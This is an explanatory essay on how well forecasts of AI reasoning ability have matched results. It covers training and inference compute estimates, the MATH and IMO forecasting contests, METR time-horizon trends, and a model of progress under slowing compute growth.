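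Hardware gives an independent estimate of training compute. Leaked data cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. In 95 days, those chips could have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed, or about 2 × 10^25 at a third of full speed. For newer models, outsiders rarely know the number of chips or the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers. This gives only a loose upper limit on any one run, because developers also use the same chips to serve customers and run experiments.

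An error in the compute estimate leads to an error in the predicted score. In the formula by Mertens and colleagues, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2. If the compute estimate could be three times too high or too low, a forecast of 40% on MMLU-Pro becomes a range from 31% to 49%, without counting any other source of error.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports a different figure, the loss of the company's base models on its internal code, which it calls log-perplexity. The loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If the unit is nats, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the mathematics model. Outsiders can use these losses without knowing the compute, but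 they still need a curve relating loss to ability. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear at about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which.

Base-model loss also doesn't reflect most of the recent gains in reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads OpenAI's plot in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-5, released between those two, solved far more of the hard planning problems than GPT-4.1. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted the plot, and Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact. But Pachocki himself notes that chain of thought greatly increases ability without lowering this loss.

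Other developers can publish comparable losses only if they use the same test text. Microsoft did this with OpenAI's permission and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model. Anthropic had not published its losses when Mowshowitz wrote. Earlier that month, it had also withheld data from a study of its research speed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

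A forecaster without compute figures can still test a released model at several token budgets, with the harness fixed, and extend the curve of its scores. To forecast the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster has to instead extend the trend in past models' scores by release date, and assume that whatever drove the trend will continue.

### One measure for all the compute

The simplest combined measure would add up the FLOP from pre-training, RL and inference, but it would give inference almost no weight. The model with 70 billion parameters used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training. Writing 50 million tokens takes it about 7 × 10^18 FLOP (more if attention over long texts is included), or roughly a millionth of that. In AISI's tests, a budget of 50 million tokens made the time horizon seven times as long as a budget of 2.5 million did, yet the combined measure would be practically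 the same for both.

An exchange rate is more promising. MIRI, which studied whether inference scaling undermines legal thresholds on training compute, found that saving a factor of 10 in training compute costs a factor of about 25 (10^1.4) in inference compute. A combined measure could then be

log₁₀(training compute) + log₁₀(inference compute) / 1.4.

On this scale, using 20 times as many tokens is equivalent to using about 8.5 times as much training compute. MIRI also found that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget.

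But no single exchange rate between training and inference compute can hold everywhere. MIRI's rate varies with the task, because larger models gained more per token on hard, long tasks and smaller ones gained more on easy tasks. The gains from inference also plateau, after which more inference can't make up for less training. RL complicates the forecast further, because Epoch AI's tenfold compute saving from reasoning training presumably includes some of the benefit of longer answers. A forecaster who applied both rates would count that benefit twice. Ord separates the effect of RL from that of longer answers by comparing models before and after RL at the same number of tokens, but someone has to repeat this comparison for every benchmark.

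*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) treats training and inference as separate inputs. It models an answer as a random walk over a graph of skills learned in training, and derives the chance of success and the compute required for several methods, including chain of thought and repeated attempts. The theory reproduces the linear relationship between accuracy and the logarithm of compute, and explains how written reasoning can raise scores on tasks where larger models alone do no better. Using it to forecast would require estimates of the task's difficulty and the model's skills.

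A forecaster is better off with separate figures for pre-training compute, RL compute and tokens per task, along with a description of the harness. The harness can't be measured in FLOP, but changing it moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points at the same reasoning effort.

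## How accurate have forecasts of AI reasoning been?

Researchers usually test a scaling curve against the results of existing models that they left out when fitting it. Forecasting a model's score before anyone has built it is harder. Since 2021, several groups have made such forecasts for mathematics, programming and long software tasks.

### The 2021 contest on MATH

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school maths competitions, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Their best model got 6.9% right. They forecast that if accuracy kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Their GPT-2 results give roughly that figure. Accuracy rose from 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% with 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase.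 At that rate, reaching 40% would take 26 more tenfold increases. They concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the team, then commissioned forecasts through the prediction platform Hypermind. Some 60 to 70 people competed for $5,000 per benchmark by predicting the best score on 30 June of each of the next four years. For MATH, their combined forecast was 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought that this was fast. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, reports how the first year turned out:

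| Benchmark | Content | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest maths | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Images altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, models had nearly reached the 2025 forecast three years early.

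The miss was so large partly by chance, because Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline. The published record until then was 6.9%, so if the paper had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic.

The forecasters also stood to earn only about $20 per question on average, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter. But these problems don't explain the miss. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 score, with no limit on the range. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

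### What the forecasters missed

The record came from Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They took Google's PaLM models, trained them further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, and had them write out solutions. They then sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. The table gives the MATH scores at each stage.

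| Parameters | PaLM | After maths training | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

If a straight line through the two largest PaLM models held, scale alone would reach this result of 50.3% only after almost nine more tenfold increases in model size. Maths training on 26 billion tokens added 25 points to the largest model's score. This training took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 3% of PaLM's pre-training compute. After the same kind of training, even the smallest model beat the original 540-billion-parameter model.

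Voting added another 17 points without any training. It works because wrong solutions tend to give different answers, so the correct answer can be the most common one even when most solutions are wrong. If a model gives the right answer 34% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the most common of 64 answers will nearly always be right.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that one part of this method, writing out a solution before answering, made models do worse, as one would expect when each step is still unreliable. The benefit of maths training would also have been hard to predict from GSM8K, another maths test, where it raised the largest model's score only from 56.5% to 58.8%.

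### A better second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He reports in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) that the MATH record rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. He had listed possible improvements and estimated how much each might add. By his reasoning, a larger and better-trained model was worth about 6 points on MATH. He attributes much of the remaining gain to OpenAI training GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, a step meant only to standardize their format.

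Steinhardt also found mistakes in his reasoning. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and he had not considered that the next record might come from a model with less specialized training than Minerva. The model that set the record had trained on 1.5 billion tokens of maths text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. A forecast can end up close to the actual result because errors like these partly cancel.

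The question's rules also mattered, because they excluded calculators. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%. By running code, a model can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers, so scores with and without code measure different abilities.

Steinhardt judged that the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well as he had. He ranked AI experts from a 2022 tournament above its superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record. Later results supported that ranking. The tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 participants, asked about risks from AI, pandemics and other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

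| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants weren't cautious about every technology. They expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The four AI results are not independent evidence, however, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who got that wrong would probably miss all four.

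### Gold at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest in which school students write proofs for six problems. In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared their predictions of whether an AI system would win gold at any of the 2022 to 2025 contests. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano (2022) explains in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that the question was a weak test of extrapolation because there was almost no trend to extend.

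In July 2025, a Google system and an OpenAI system each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had thought this result twice as likely as Christiano had, but still unlikely. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei of OpenAI recalls that in his first week at the company he too thought gold in 2025 was very unlikely.

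One result can't show that an 8% forecast was wrong, because events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve. The medal also depended on which problems came up. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, coach of the US team, which run up to 50. The systems solved the five problems rated 25 or less and missed the one rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems that easy. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, so Epoch AI saw the medal mainly as evidence of better reliability.

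Christiano had expected luck to play a large part. He argued that an AI system with four contests to try would probably get at least one favourable set of problems. He put the chance of a system solving the hardest problem in any of the four years at only 4%, and neither system did so in 2025.

Forecasters had much more evidence closer to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that Google's specialized AlphaProof system had solved four of the six problems in 2024. The best general models could already solve two of the six problems on the comparable US contest.

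### Expert panels and very hard tests

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems, which matched the forecast for 2030. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute takes this as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

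However, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment under the post. A model with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 58% could plausibly get that result. The forecasts were also for the best score on any set, so a lucky result counts. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty, and with many models and several sets, at least one model will probably get a lucky score. The forecasters may therefore have underestimated both the models and the effect of the scoring rule. They also disagreed a good deal, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

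Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of maths problems, rose faster still. The best model solved about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026. The corrected set, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), has 43 problems instead of 50, and the correction dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems overall. But if Tier 4 had a similar share of errors, they could explain less than half of the difference in scores.

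The first scores on MATH and Tier 4 were near the bottom of the scale and, like other scores that low, gave little indication of how soon models would do well.

### Forecasts that were close or too fast

Some forecasts have overestimated progress. The 2021 contest's forecast was too high on altered images, and Steinhardt's 2022 forecast was slightly too high on MATH. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, later reviewed forecasts on Metaculus and cited an analysis of 64 AI questions that had resolved by July 2021. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress.

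*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and then improve very quickly. Its authors graded their own predictions and found that actual progress had been slower than the scenario described.

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate than the longer ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. The median forecasts were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. They were close on OSWorld, where models operate a computer, and on SWE-bench Verified, where they fix software bugs. The only large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. These forecasters had an advantage because most of the scores had already begun to rise.

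### Extending a line through time

Forecasters without compute figures can plot past results by release date and extend the trend. The best-known such trend is in METR's 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, fits a curve of each model's success rate against those times, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's first study, in 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

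The doubling time depends on which models are included in the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates it at 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The table starts from METR's 214-minute horizon for GPT-5 and extends it at each rate.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon one year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
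| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 hours | 47 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 25 hours | 170 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 61 hours | 1,050 hours |

After two years, the first forecast is about a week of full-time work and the last is about half a year. The data so far favour the faster rates. Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5, when the three lines predict horizons of 7, 9 and 15 hours. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours. The comparison is rough because METR corrected its method in March 2026, which shortened recent horizons by up to 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes another forecast that was too slow, a mid-January prediction of the 50% horizon for 2026 that the forecaster thought clearly too conservative by early March.

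A trend fitted over a longer period includes more models, but many of them predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning. Fitting only recent models describes current methods better, but with fewer models, each new one can shift the slope. If the faster growth came from a rapid rise in RL compute, it may end once RL takes up most of the training budget.

Checking these forecasts has become difficult. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. When a model solves nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few of the longest tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.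 METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses many benchmarks instead. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Extending that earlier rate from GPT-4's score would have predicted about 154 for September 2026, 13 points below GPT-6 Astra's score.

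The change came a few months before OpenAI announced o1, so reasoning training is a plausible cause of much of the later growth, but a trend line over release dates can't separate its effect from that of other causes. An overall index also hides differences between skills, so a correct forecast of the index could still be wrong about a particular skill, such as maths. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's models have done better on software engineering than their overall index suggests, and worse on maths. The maths gap had narrowed to within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

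### If growth in compute slows

A line through calendar time works as long as everything behind it keeps growing at the same pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out what would happen if compute did not. They assume that the horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, A. Growth in the horizon is then

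growth of Y = g × (growth of C + growth of A)

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm, and g measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute.

The estimate of g comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, whose members differ mainly in training compute. It is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Combined with METR's data, this implies that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If the horizon doubles every seven months, training compute and better algorithms would each account for about half of the growth. The uncertainty is very large, though, with a 95% range for the yearly gain from algorithms of about 2 to 37 times.

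It might seem that a slowdown in compute would affect only the first half. But researchers need compute to find better algorithms, because they test ideas by training models. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of research:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−b) × E^m

E is the compute used for experiments, m measures how much more experiments help, and b measures how much harder ideas become to find. In the long run, A grows at m/b times the rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, the horizon's growth is

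growth of Y = g × (1 + m/b) × growth of research compute.

If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the horizon's logarithm, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because models reach the easier ones before most of the slowdown.

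The evidence for the constant g is limited. The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two model families. The researchers inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores, and measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR normally does. The curves also flattened somewhat among the largest models, though such a slight bend is hard to see in 30 data points. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

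The model assumes that compute, rather than researchers' time, limits the search for better algorithms, so it excludes the possibility of AI systems speeding up the search by doing the research. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little if their number keeps growing as before. Halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The assumption of steady growth has also become harder to defend. Whitfill and colleagues based their model on the fact that horizons and research compute had both grown at constant rates since 2019. METR later estimated that the horizon doubling time since 2024 was less than half its long-run value. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that would require research compute to have grown more than twice as fast as before. If it did not, either g rose or algorithms improved faster than the model allows. In either case,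 the past ratio between horizon growth and compute growth is a poor guide to the future ratio.

### Did compute help the forecasters?

The contests don't show whether forecasts based on compute, trends or judgement were most accurate, because their organizers compared experts with generalists and did not group people by method. The closest evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, or even the assumption that nothing would change, across 38 resolved questions. The median of their forecasts was more accurate, but it did not beat the trend either. Most of these questions had nothing to do with AI, and many concerned slow changes or unlikely events, which simple rules predict well.

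Individual forecasts have varied in accuracy. The one based only on model size, which predicted that a model would need 10^35 parameters to score 40% on MATH, was too high by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Steinhardt's forecast for 2023, which included scale as one of several causes, was fairly accurate, but it represents only one person's answers to two questions. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming score with data from its own small training runs, which none of the outside forecasters had.

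Whitfill and colleagues' forecast can't yet be tested against a plain extension of the horizon trend, because OpenAI's projected compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and the two methods predict nearly the same thing until then. In a better test, forecasters would record how much compute they expect as well as the score. Once the result was known, someone could rerun each forecaster's method with the actual compute. The forecasts would improve if the main error was in predicting compute, and stay just as wrong if the error was in predicting ability from compute.
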